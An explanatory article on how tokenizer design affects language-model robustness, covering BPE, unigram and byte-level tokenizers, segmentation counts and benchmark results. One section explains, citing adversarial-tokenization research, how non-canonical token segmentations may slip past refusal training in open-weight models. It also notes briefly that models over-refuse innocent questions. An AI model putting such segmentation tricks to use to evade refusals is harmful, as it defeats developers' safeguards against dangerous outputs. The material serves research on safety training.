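# How tokenizer design affects the robustness and safety training of language models

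## How text becomes tokens, and what refusal training sees

A tokenizer splits text into units called tokens before a language model processes it. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model and seldom change it afterwards, so its design affects every later stage of training. They choose the algorithm that picks the tokens, the text the algorithm learns from, and the number of distinct tokens it may keep. These choices matter for robustness, which is how well a model handles changes to its input that don't alter the meaning, such as typing errors. They may also matter for safety training, in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, among other things. Safety training works on tokens rather than text, and the same sentence can reach a model as many different token sequences.

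### Tokens, vocabulary and embeddings

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer must first convert text into integer IDs. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of strings, called tokens, each paired with an ID, and it cuts text into strings from that vocabulary. Each way of cutting a text is called a segmentation. The model then uses each ID to look up a row of learned numbers in its embedding table, a matrix with one row per token. The rest of the model receives only these rows and the order of the tokens.

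A token's ID does not encode its spelling. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the word "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, one embedding row has to represent both the animal and the plural. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) gives a starker example. With the same vocabulary, "Hello World" can become the IDs 13586, 137, 255 if the first cut comes after "Hell", or 320, 7363, 255 if it comes after "H". Only the last ID, for "world", is the same, and a translation model treats the two sequences as different inputs.

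Early neural translation systems used whole words as tokens. Their vocabularies typically stopped at 30,000 to 50,000 words, so they could not read or write any others. Using single characters removes that limit but produces much longer sequences, which take more computation to process. Subword tokenization is a compromise that keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces.

### Byte-pair encoding

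Most current models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which began in 1994 as a technique for compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text. Their learning procedure runs as follows:

1. Split every word in the training text into characters and add a marker for the end of the word.
2. Count all adjacent pairs of symbols, giving frequent words more weight.
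3. Join the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, add that symbol to the vocabulary, and record the merge.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list of merges has the desired length.

The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, and the number of merges is the only setting the developer has to choose.

Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example using the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges join "r" to the end-of-word marker, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the word-final "r". To segment a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It therefore splits "lower", which was not in the training list, into two learned tokens, "low" and "er".

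BPE needs a priority order for its merges because applying them in a different order could produce different tokens. In *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) define each step as applying the highest-priority merge possible anywhere in the text, at its leftmost occurrence. Their example uses four merges, in this order: a+b, a+bc, b+c, ab+c. On the string "abcbcab", the first merge applies twice and gives ab, c, b, c, ab. The second can't apply because there is no "bc" token yet. The third creates one, giving ab, c, bc, ab, and the fourth then gives abc, bc, ab. Two widely used implementations, SentencePiece and HuggingFace, follow slightly different versions of the rule, but Berglund and van der Merwe prove that both give the same result whenever the merge list comes from ordinary training.

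Before merging, most tokenizers also split the text at spaces and similar boundaries, a step called pre-tokenization. Merges cannot cross these boundaries, so in most systems "New York" cannot become one token, however often it occurs. GPT-2's tokenizer always separates "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model, does not force that split.

### Unigram tokenizers and WordPiece

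BPE builds a vocabulary up from characters, whereas Kudo's unigram tokenizer starts with a vocabulary that is far too large and prunes it. The starting vocabulary might contain every character plus the most frequent substrings in the training text. An estimation procedure sets the token probabilities to make the training text as likely as possible. The algorithm then calculates how much that likelihood would fall without each token, keeps the tokens whose removal would lower it most (Kudo suggests the top 80%), and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the target size. It always keeps single characters so that every word can still be spelled.

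The probabilities also settle how to cut. Kudo assumes that tokens occur independently, which makes the probability of a segmentation simply the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the tokenizer picks the segmentation with the highest product. Take a vocabulary of eight tokens with invented probabilities: c 0.10, a 0.15, t 0.15, s 0.20, ca 0.05, at 0.10, ts 0.05 and cat 0.20. The string "cats" then has these segmentations:

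| Segmentation | Probability |
|---|---|
| cat, s | 0.04 |
| ca, ts | 0.0025 |
| c, at, s | 0.002 |
| ca, t, s | 0.0015 |
| c, a, ts | 0.00075 |
| c, a, t, s | 0.00045 |

The top-ranked segmentation is [cat, s], with about 85% of the total. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard search method, finds it without listing the others, which would be impractical for anything longer than a word or two. Developers can also use the ranking, which basic BPE does not provide, to sample segmentations at random during training.

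WordPiece, the tokenizer used in Google's BERT model, is closely related to BPE. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, traces it to 2012 work on Japanese and Korean, where spaces don't reliably separate single words. WordPiece merges pairs as BPE does, but it chooses the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text instead of the most frequent pair. Unlike BPE, it splits each word by working from the left and always taking the longest token that fits, as Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*. It splits "cats" into "cat" and "s". *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out that this greedy rule works with any subword vocabulary, so the method for building a vocabulary can be chosen separately from the method for splitting words.

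### Byte-level BPE and byte-level models

The word "byte" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because it appears in the names of two quite different designs.

Computers store text as bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and the common UTF-8 standard encodes each character as one to four bytes. Byte-level BPE, a variant described in *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords* (2019), starts from bytes instead of characters, and its vocabulary contains single bytes and frequent runs of bytes. If the starting vocabulary includes all 256 byte values, the tokenizer can segment any text, including scripts and emoji that were absent from its training text. However, some tokens are fragments of characters, and Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that a tokenizer with such tokens can always produce sequences that are not valid text.

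The GPT models use byte-level BPE (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*). A model with this kind of tokenizer still takes subwords as input, rather than single bytes. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token with the Llama 3 tokenizer on educational web text.

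A byte-level model skips the merges and takes raw bytes as input. Google's ByT5 is the standard example, with a vocabulary of little more than the 256 byte values. Gigant and colleagues think it is wrong to call such models "tokenizer-free", as people often do, because UTF-8 is itself a fixed way of dividing text into units. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue that these models move the design problem into the network, which has to learn which bytes belong together.

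*One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes, explains that a BPE model produces the three bytes of a Chinese character in one sampling decision, while a byte model needs three. Each extra decision can introduce an error, and in the converted model's samples a multiplication sign occasionally turned into a geometric shape that begins with the same byte. The two designs differ even more in segmentation. A string has exactly one segmentation when every token is a single byte, whereas byte-level BPE allows as many alternatives as any other subword method.

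### Canonical and non-canonical segmentations

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into [p, enguin]. Its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so [peng, uin] spells the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses this example to distinguish canonical from non-canonical segmentations. The canonical segmentation of a string is the one the model's tokenizer normally produces. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same string is non-canonical.

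The canonical segmentation depends on the tokenizer's rules as well as its vocabulary. BPE could produce the same eight-token vocabulary as in the "cats" example with its merges in different orders. If the order is c+a, ca+t, a+t, t+s, BPE segments "cats" as [cat, s]. If the order is c+a, a+t, t+s, ca+t, the third merge joins "t" to "s" before the fourth can join it to "ca", and the result is [ca, ts].

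The number of segmentations follows from a simple recurrence. For each position in the string, look at every token that could end there, find the number of segmentations of the text before that token, and add these numbers up. The empty string counts as having one segmentation. For "cats", with the same eight tokens:

- "c" has 1 segmentation, the token c.
- "ca" has 2: a after "c", or the token ca.
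- "cat" has 4: t after either of the 2 segmentations of "ca", at after "c", or the token cat.
- "cats" has 6: s after any of the 4 segmentations of "cat", or ts after either of the 2 segmentations of "ca".

Each count is a sum of earlier counts, so the total grows exponentially with length. If every pair of neighbouring letters were a token and nothing longer were, each count would be the sum of the previous two. This is the Fibonacci sequence, which grows by a factor of about 1.6 per letter. The counts multiply across words, so a request of twenty words with six segmentations each has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible segmentations, only one of which is canonical.

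Models normally train only on the canonical segmentation of a text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternatives as entirely unseen during training for the models it studies. Some of the individual tokens in those alternatives may also be nearly unseen. Sennrich and colleagues noticed that BPE creates the symbol "safeguar" as a step towards "safeguard", and that the next merge then absorbs every occurrence of it in their training text. A non-canonical segmentation can use such a token, whose embedding will have had very little training. Alqahtani and colleagues list under-trained tokens among the known causes of erratic output.

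A misspelling, by contrast, changes the string itself. The tokenizer produces the canonical segmentation of the misspelled string, which may look nothing like that of the correct one. Anyone can cause this by typing into an ordinary chat window. Giving a model a non-canonical segmentation requires direct access to the token input, which people have when they run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

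### What refusal training optimizes

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the basic recipe: developers collect harmful queries, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Write x for the text of a request, τ(x) for its canonical segmentation, and y for the tokens of the refusal. The training adjusts the model's probabilities p so as to make this loss small, on average over all the pairs:

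loss = −log p(y | τ(x))

The bar means "given". The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the refusal after reading the request. By convention, only the response's tokens contribute to the loss, as Zheng and colleagues explain, so the request serves only as the condition.

Preference optimization often follows. Here the developer supplies two responses to each request, a preferred one y⁺ (for a harmful request, the refusal) and a rejected one y⁻ (the compliant answer). In direct preference optimization, a common version, the loss is

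loss = −log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺ | τ(x)) / p₀(y⁺ | τ(x)) − log p(y⁻ | τ(x)) / p₀(y⁻ | τ(x)) ] )

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the copy. Training lowers this loss by making the refusal more likely, relative to the compliant answer, than it was in p₀.

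Both formulas condition only on τ(x), the canonical segmentation. If u is another segmentation of the same harmful request, p(y | u) appears in neither. Two models that behave identically on the canonical segmentation of every training request would therefore have the same loss, even if one refused every other segmentation and the other complied with all of them.

Training on τ(x) also changes the model's behaviour on u, because the same weights process both. If the model represents a request similarly whether it contains [peng, uin] or [p, enguin], a refusal that depends on that representation should carry over to u. If the refusal depends on particular tokens, it may not. Xue and colleagues argue that fine-tuning trains a model to respond to "refusal triggers", cues in the training queries that include harmless wording as well as harmful content, and that this explains why models refuse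 innocent questions. A model that relies on such cues might also fail to refuse a harmful request when they are missing, though this extrapolates from their argument, which concerns overrefusal and not segmentation.

Geh and colleagues make the stronger claim that safety training moves probability away from harmful answers mainly near the canonical segmentation, and that neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference alignment takes the alternatives into account. The second part follows directly from the formulas. The first is an empirical hypothesis that could hold for one model and fail for another. Even where it holds, the model is more dangerous only if it also understands the alternative segmentations, since failing to refuse [peng, uin] adds no danger if the model cannot make sense of it.

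Any test therefore has to distinguish useful harmful answers from muddled ones. Geh and colleagues use the StrongREJECT score, which rates how fully a response answers a harmful request from 0 to 1, with higher scores being less safe. They prefer it because other automatic judges often give credit to responses that neither refuse nor properly answer.

### Why the tokenizer is a hidden variable

Researchers usually report safety results with the model's name and size, but rarely mention the tokenizer as a possible cause, although it differs between most of the models they compare. This is partly because developers choose the tokenizer so early. In a position paper without new experiments, Alqahtani and colleagues observe that developers often choose the algorithm for convenience, that many projects reuse an existing tokenizer, and that documentation is poor. As examples of reuse, Altıntaş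 and colleagues mention that Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged, and that the Pythia and MPT-7B-8k models use GPT-NeoX-20B's.

A more serious obstacle is that models with different tokenizers usually differ in nearly everything else too. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3 and Llama 3. Comparing them can't show which has the better tokenizer, because they also differ in training data, length of training and architecture. For refusals, safety training is another difference. Geh and colleagues tested Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, and within each model they could compare the canonical segmentation with others while everything else stayed the same. A difference between Llama 3 and Gemma 2, however, could come from the tokenizer or from any of these other factors.

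Comparing successive generations of one model family doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because each new vocabulary came with a new model and new training data. OpenAI went from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to about 100,000 in GPT-4 and 200,000 in GPT-4o. Meta kept 32,000 for the first two Llama generations, then switched to a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary in Llama 3. Vocabulary size itself also affects refusals, because adding tokens can only increase the number of ways to split a given request into tokens, and so the number of segmentations that refusal training never covers.

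Changing a model's tokenizer changes several things at once, even in a perfectly controlled experiment. Gigant and colleagues point out that the tokenizer sets the vocabulary size, the sequence length and how much text the model processes for a given amount of computation. By their figures, a subword model processes roughly four times as much text as a byte-level model with the same computation. They tried to separate these effects by simulating them one at a time in a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. Processing more text and having information about subword boundaries helped most, while extra embedding parameters added little. They measured the model's loss on held-out text, so the result concerns how well a model learns language, not how it learns to refuse.

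Researchers often summarize a tokenizer by its fertility, the average number of tokens it uses per word of a language. Alqahtani and colleagues give the example of an Arabic word that means "and they will recognize it", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into eleven tokens and Llama 3.1's splits into three. Erdogan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted tokens per character. On Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most of the GPT tokenizers they tested used several times as many tokens as a multilingual tokenizer, though the newest GPT tokenizer came much closer. Fertility is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into it. A tokenizer designed around the parts of Arabic words needs five tokens for Alqahtani's Arabic word, two more than Llama 3.1's, but it isn't obviously worse. Two tokenizers with equal fertility can also split words in very different places.

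Training models that differ only in their tokenizer avoids this confounding. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a large study that did this, holding architecture, training text, token budget and optimization constant. The choice of tokenizer affected performance in every language studied, especially those with the least training data, and the tokenizer statistics that correlated with better performance differed between languages. Here too, performance meant how well the models predict text.

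## Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues trained the fourteen TokSuite models from a single recipe and changed only the tokenizer. Each model has the Llama 3.2 architecture, with about a billion parameters outside its embeddings, and trained for 100,000 steps on documents in the same order. English made up about 40% of the training mixture, and Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish 15% each. The models' random starting values also match. The researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and drew one initial embedding per entry, so a token that two tokenizers share starts with the same embedding in both models.

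The tokenizers come from existing models. Nine use BPE: those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Phi-3, BLOOM, Aya, Comma and Mistral's Tekken. XGLM uses a unigram tokenizer, mBERT uses WordPiece, and ByT5 reads single bytes. Gemma 2's type is unclear, because Google's paper describes its tokenizer as unigram while the published implementation specifies BPE. TokenMonster is a custom design that looks ahead before choosing where to split the text, and its 32,000 tokens were learned from English text only. Vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5 to about 256,000 for Gemma 2 and XGLM.

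The test begins with 40 easy multiple-choice completions, such as "The capital of France is", which most of the models get right. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them by hand in ways that real users might. The alterations include Turkish typed on an English keyboard, Chinese in Latin letters (Pinyin), Farsi with its optional vowel marks, typing errors, scanning errors, and decorative Unicode lettering. Separate arithmetic and science questions include LaTeX formulas and chemical diagrams. The benchmark has nearly 5,000 items.

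The score is the relative drop in accuracy, (A − P) / A, where A is a model's accuracy on the original questions and P is its accuracy on the altered ones. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered questions.

### What the alterations cost

| Alteration | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
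| Other keyboards and scripts, non-English | 0.31 | TokenMonster 0.23 | Qwen 3 0.36 |
| Diacritics, non-English | 0.44 | TokenMonster 0.33 | Llama 3.2 0.55 |
| Spelling and grammar, English | 0.11 | ByT5 0.04 | Tekken 0.18 |
| Spelling and grammar, non-English | 0.08 | TokenMonster 0.01 | Gemma 2 0.15 |
| Word forms and contractions, English | 0.24 | BLOOM, Comma 0.18 | Tekken 0.31 |
| Word forms and contractions, non-English | 0.04 | TokenMonster −0.07 | BLOOM 0.11 |
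| Noise, English | 0.15 | TokenMonster 0.10 | Aya 0.19 |
| Noise, non-English | 0.21 | TokenMonster, ByT5, BLOOM 0.18 | Gemma 2, Aya 0.25 |
| LaTeX | 0.22 | mBERT 0.14 | XGLM 0.29 |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 0.28 | TokenMonster 0.10 | Tekken 0.43 |
| Unicode styling | 0.53 | XGLM 0.11 | Comma, mBERT 0.61 |

Averaged over all eleven rows, TokenMonster has a drop of 0.17. ByT5, BLOOM, Comma and XGLM follow at 0.22, and the other nine lie between 0.24 and 0.27. The order changes a good deal from one language to the next:

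| Language and alteration | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, spelling errors | 0.14 | ByT5 0.06 | Tekken 0.24 |
| Turkish, spelling errors | 0.22 | TokenMonster 0.04 | mBERT 0.41 |
| Italian, wrong accents | 0.10 | GPT-2 −0.02 | Comma 0.30 |
| Farsi, added vowel marks | 0.41 | TokenMonster 0.21 | Llama 3.2 0.60 |
| Farsi in Latin letters | 0.55 | Gemma 2 0.40 | Qwen 3 0.68 |
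| Chinese in Pinyin | 0.60 | ByT5 0.46 | GPT-2, GPT-4o 0.67 |

Altıntaş and colleagues attribute much of the damage from noise to fragmentation. A misplaced space turns the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("day count") into *güns ayısı*, which Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits into gü, ns, ay, ısı, pieces that have little to do with either word. ByT5's bytes change only where the space moved. But fragmentation can't explain all the damage. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models fail, although each word is a single token.

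The researchers suggest that TokenMonster's advantage comes from consistency. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space, and Gemma 2's tokenizer has others for the capitalized forms. TokenMonster's tokenizer merges such variants, so the model sees the same word as the same tokens more often. This explanation is a guess made after the results were known, and no experiment tested whether the advantage would disappear without this feature.

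XGLM's result on Unicode styling has a firmer explanation. Its tokenizer first applies NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces many decorative characters with plain ones. XGLM did worse than any other model on styles that NFKC doesn't convert, such as upside-down text. The conversion also prevents the model from reading or writing the replaced characters.

### How far to trust the ranking

Most of the gaps in the average scores are too small to mean much. When the researchers retrained the Llama 3.2 model from other random starting values, its average drop was 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. A difference of 0.03 can therefore arise without changing the tokenizer, and that is over half the gap between second place and last. TokenMonster's lead is larger than 0.03.

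The relative drop also makes models that were weak to begin with look more robust. TokenMonster answered 76% of the original questions correctly, the lowest figure of the fourteen, against 88% for Qwen 3. Applying each model's average drop to its original accuracy gives roughly 63% for TokenMonster and 65% for Qwen 3 on altered questions, so TokenMonster's smaller drop doesn't put it ahead. The problem is more pronounced in a decoding experiment on the Gemma 2 model, where computing the model's probabilities byte by byte cut its average drop from 0.26 to 0.17 but also lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 86% to 65%.

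Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the size of the model. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The largest model was no better than the smallest on Unicode styling, but on noise the drop roughly halved, from 0.26 to 0.14 for non-English text and from 0.20 to 0.09 for English. Released models, which have trained on far more text, also did better. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model had an average drop of 0.11, against 0.26 for the small model with the same tokenizer. That comparison can't separate the effects of size and training data, because both differ, but it suggests that ordinary scaling reduces the drop somewhat.

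### Equal tokens, unequal text

The fourteen models each trained on about 100 billion tokens, but on different amounts of text, because their tokenizers average different numbers of bytes per token. The total was 100 gigabytes for ByT5, 216 for TokenMonster, 264 for GPT-2, 452 for Llama 3.2 and 477 for XGLM. Part of the difference between two models is therefore how much text they trained on.

If the models train on the same text instead, some train for many more steps. Altıntaş and colleagues chose equal token counts for this reason, and because developers normally set training budgets in tokens. As a check, they also trained four models on identical text. Comma's tokenizer encoded that text in 170 billion tokens, compared with 105 billion for Llama 3.2's.

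| Tokenizer | Average drop, equal tokens | Average drop, equal text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

They take this to confirm that the amount of training text doesn't explain robustness. Scores did stay about the same overall, but Comma's lead over the other three disappeared. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two models trained on the least text. ByT5 scored well on misspellings despite that handicap, but having less training text may partly explain its lower accuracy on the original questions.

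### Bits per byte

Average loss per token, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is also hard to compare across tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces gives its model smaller and easier predictions. Suppose one model splits a 12-byte phrase into three tokens and has a loss of 8 bits on each, while another splits it into six and has a loss of 4 bits on each. The second model has half the loss per token, but both assign the phrase the same probability, 2⁻²⁴.

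Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / bytes = (tokens per byte) × (average bits per token)

Both models in the example score 24 / 12 = 2. Lower is better.

### Twenty-five pairs with one change each

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* uses this measure to test design choices one at a time. The researchers built 52 of their 54 tokenizers themselves, kept every vocabulary near 128,000 tokens, and trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each tokenizer on about 9.2 billion tokens. The results include 25 pairs of models whose tokenizers differ in a single choice. The table gives the change in bits per byte, averaged over 31 languages, when the second option replaces the first. Changes smaller than about 0.0033 could come from random variation between training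 runs.

| What changed | Pairs | Change in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer training text: balanced mixture to English only | 3 | +0.0238 to +0.0386 |
| Balanced mixture to mostly code | 1 | +0.0189 |
| All 31 languages to the largest 6, or the largest 21 | 2 | +0.0202, +0.0121 |
| BPE to unigram | 3 | +0.0285 to +0.0323 |
| BPE to SuperBPE, which can merge across spaces | 1 | +0.0130 |
| BPE to parity-aware BPE, meant to treat languages more evenly | 1 | +0.0200 |
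| Parity-aware BPE to a combination with SuperBPE | 1 | −0.0025 |
| Pre-tokenization rule | 6 | −0.0070 to +0.0049 |
| Unicode normalization added | 3 | −0.0038 to −0.0019 |
| Minor training settings | 4 | −0.0084 to +0.0044 |

Training the tokenizer on English alone produced the largest change. An increase of 0.0386 looks tiny, but over a 100-byte sentence it adds up to nearly 4 bits, which means that the model gives the sentence about a fifteenth of the probability. (The two smaller English-only figures come from tokenizers with a construction defect that slightly lowers the score, so they may be too low.)

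The size of the effect follows from how BPE works. A tokenizer trained without Korean text learns no Korean merges, so it splits Korean into bytes and short fragments, while its whole vocabulary goes to strings that are common in English. The average counts all 31 languages equally, so the 30 other than English can raise it. Training every model on the same number of tokens adds to the damage, because text split into more tokens reaches that limit sooner. For a typical language left out of the tokenizer's training text, the model was trained on 18% less text than when the language was included, and the languages that lost the most text tended to show the most damage. Some of the English-only effect therefore comes from having less training text, but the model pairs don't show how much. When the researchers retrained selected pairs on equal amounts of text, one of the 25 comparisons reversed.

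Giving neglected languages more of the tokenizer's training text did not help either. In one experiment, the languages with the least model training data received the largest shares, Tamil most of all. Tamil then needed only 38% as many tokens per word, but its loss rose by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language, even though the models had read the same total amount of text. About half of the rise remained when the model saw each training document only once. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn so many new tokens, though the loss rose across Tamil tokens generally, not just on rare ones.

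### Why a better score need not mean a better model

An untrained model's score in bits per byte depends on its tokenizer, despite the metric's reputation for being tokenizer-independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) test that reputation in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, using untrained models that give each of their V tokens the probability 1/V. Such a model's score is the number of tokens per byte times log₂ V. A model with the 256 byte values as its vocabulary scores exactly 8. Llama 3's tokenizer has about 128,000 tokens and, by Gigant and colleagues' figure, averages 4.75 bytes per token, so an untrained model using it scores about 3.6. Lower scores are better, so the model with Llama 3's tokenizer looks more than twice as good, although neither has learned anything.

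The size of this head start depends on the vocabulary, the algorithm and the language. With BPE on English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size is 117,000 for Russian and 504 for Hindi. With two published tokenizers of 200,000 tokens each, an untrained model scores 0.88 bits per byte better with SuperBPE than with BPE. Subtracting such a figure from a comparison of trained models would be wrong, because in the controlled pairs, where the differences are a few hundredths of a bit, the trained SuperBPE model did worse than its BPE counterpart.

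A second problem is that bits per byte can miss tokenizer differences that are related to task accuracy. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained otherwise matched models on tokenizers that varied in training text, pre-tokenization and algorithm. Statistics on how evenly and predictably a tokenizer uses its tokens correlated with bits per byte, with rank correlations of up to 0.80. Task accuracy correlated instead with structural details, such as how the tokenizer splits numbers and line breaks. For example, splitting 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567 keeps the digits aligned with thousands and millions, while splitting it into 123, 456 and 7 does not. In the 25 pairs, switching to the aligned grouping changed bits per byte by no more than would be expected by chance.

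For 85 of Meister's models, Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with scores on the same benchmarks. The correlations were −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for English grammar. A negative correlation means that better prediction went with better performance, but the strongest one accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise in the task scores weakens any correlation, but the grammar test was the least noisy of the four and showed almost no correlation.

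Their explanation comes from splitting up the cost of a correct multiple-choice answer:

bits for the answer = −log₂ P(any listed option) − log₂ P(correct option | any listed option) − log₂ P(exact wording | correct option)

Accuracy depends only on the middle term, which measures how the model divides its probability among the options. Bits per byte includes all three terms. Across 49 released models from TokSuite and TokEval, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first term, which depends on the total probability the model gives to the listed options. A tokenizer can therefore make the expected wording more probable without making the model better at choosing among the options.

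The 54-tokenizer study had similar results, with one exception. Its models' accuracy on the TokSuite questions, original and altered together, had almost no correlation with their bits per byte (−0.05), although the models scored little better than guessing outside English. On a multilingual test of cause and effect, the correlation was −0.52. Bits per byte therefore carries some information about ability, but small differences in it between tokenizers are a poor basis for predicting which model will perform better on a given task.

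### Which design choice made the difference

The tokenizer's training data has the clearest effect on text prediction, because the English-only result held under three different pre-tokenization rules. The rules mattered much less. The apparently worse results from unigram tokenization are harder to interpret because the researchers used HuggingFace's unigram trainer, which is known to perform worse than the original SentencePiece version and may account for part of the difference. Vocabulary size hardly varied, so the pairs provide no evidence about its effect.

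Robustness is harder to trace to a cause, since the TokSuite tokenizers differ from each other in several ways. Vocabulary size alone doesn't explain the results, because Phi-3 and TokenMonster have almost the same vocabulary size but average drops of 0.25 and 0.17. The results also don't show that unigram tokenizers are more robust than BPE. XGLM, a unigram tokenizer, has a good average only because of its Unicode conversion, and its drop over the other ten kinds of alteration is 0.23, slightly worse than the 0.21 average for all fourteen models. ByT5's results suggest that using bytes helps with misspellings, but two released models that pool bytes into patches did not show the same strength.

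None of these four studies applied refusal training or measured refusal. Altıntaş and colleagues trained only base models, which have had no instruction or safety training. They also ran their questions on some released chat models, with mixed results. Instruction tuning left the average drop of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.19 and lowered that of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.21 to 0.16. But the questions were about capitals and chemical formulas, and accuracy on them doesn't measure whether a model would still refuse an altered harmful request.

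## How well models understand unfamiliar segmentations

TokSuite's alterations changed both the text and its tokens. To isolate the effect of segmentation, Zheng and colleagues kept each prompt's text the same and changed only where it was split into tokens. They tested three instruction-tuned models from 2024 (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on 20 English benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics.

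The experiments used two kinds of non-canonical segmentation. The character-level kind makes every character a separate token. The random kind splits each canonical token into smaller tokens from the vocabulary, with every possible split equally likely. If the canonical segmentation of "cats" is [cat, s], the random kind can produce [ca, t, s] or [c, a, t, s], but never [ca, ts], because "ts" crosses a canonical boundary.

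### Retained performance

Zheng and colleagues report retention, a model's score with the new segmentation divided by its score with the canonical one. For example, Llama 3.1 solved 82.0% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with canonical segmentation and 70.3% with random segmentation, so its retention was 86%. The table shows average retention in percent.

| Model | Random: multiple choice | Random: short answer | Random: all | Character-level: all |
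|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.4 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71.2 | 75.4 | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These averages somewhat overstate how much the models understood, because a model can score well above zero on a multiple-choice test by guessing. On Winograd, a test with two options per question, Qwen's score fell from 72.4% to 45.8% with character-level segmentation, which is no better than guessing but still counts as 63% retention. OLMo's score on easy science questions with four options fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

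Performance also generally declined as prompts were split into more tokens. The researchers varied the segmentation gradually with BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a chosen probability, and compared the number of tokens with the canonical number. In a small check on Chinese, Qwen lost only 2 to 4 percentage points when each character was a separate token.

### When another segmentation works better

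The canonical segmentation isn't always the best one. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks that depend on spelling or digits, and Llama 3.1 did better on all of them with a different segmentation:

| Task | New segmentation | Canonical score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | Characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | Characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
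| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | Digits in threes from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

Llama 3.1's tokenizer normally groups digits in threes from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, explain why that makes addition harder, with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
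| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

With grouping from the right, each token of the sum depends on the two tokens in the same position, plus any carry: 080 + 456 gives 536, 302 + 529 gives 831, and 8 + 3 gives 11. With grouping from the left, the sum's extra digit shifts its token boundaries out of line with those of the numbers being added. To produce the sum's second token, 315, the model has to combine digits from the first and second tokens of both numbers.

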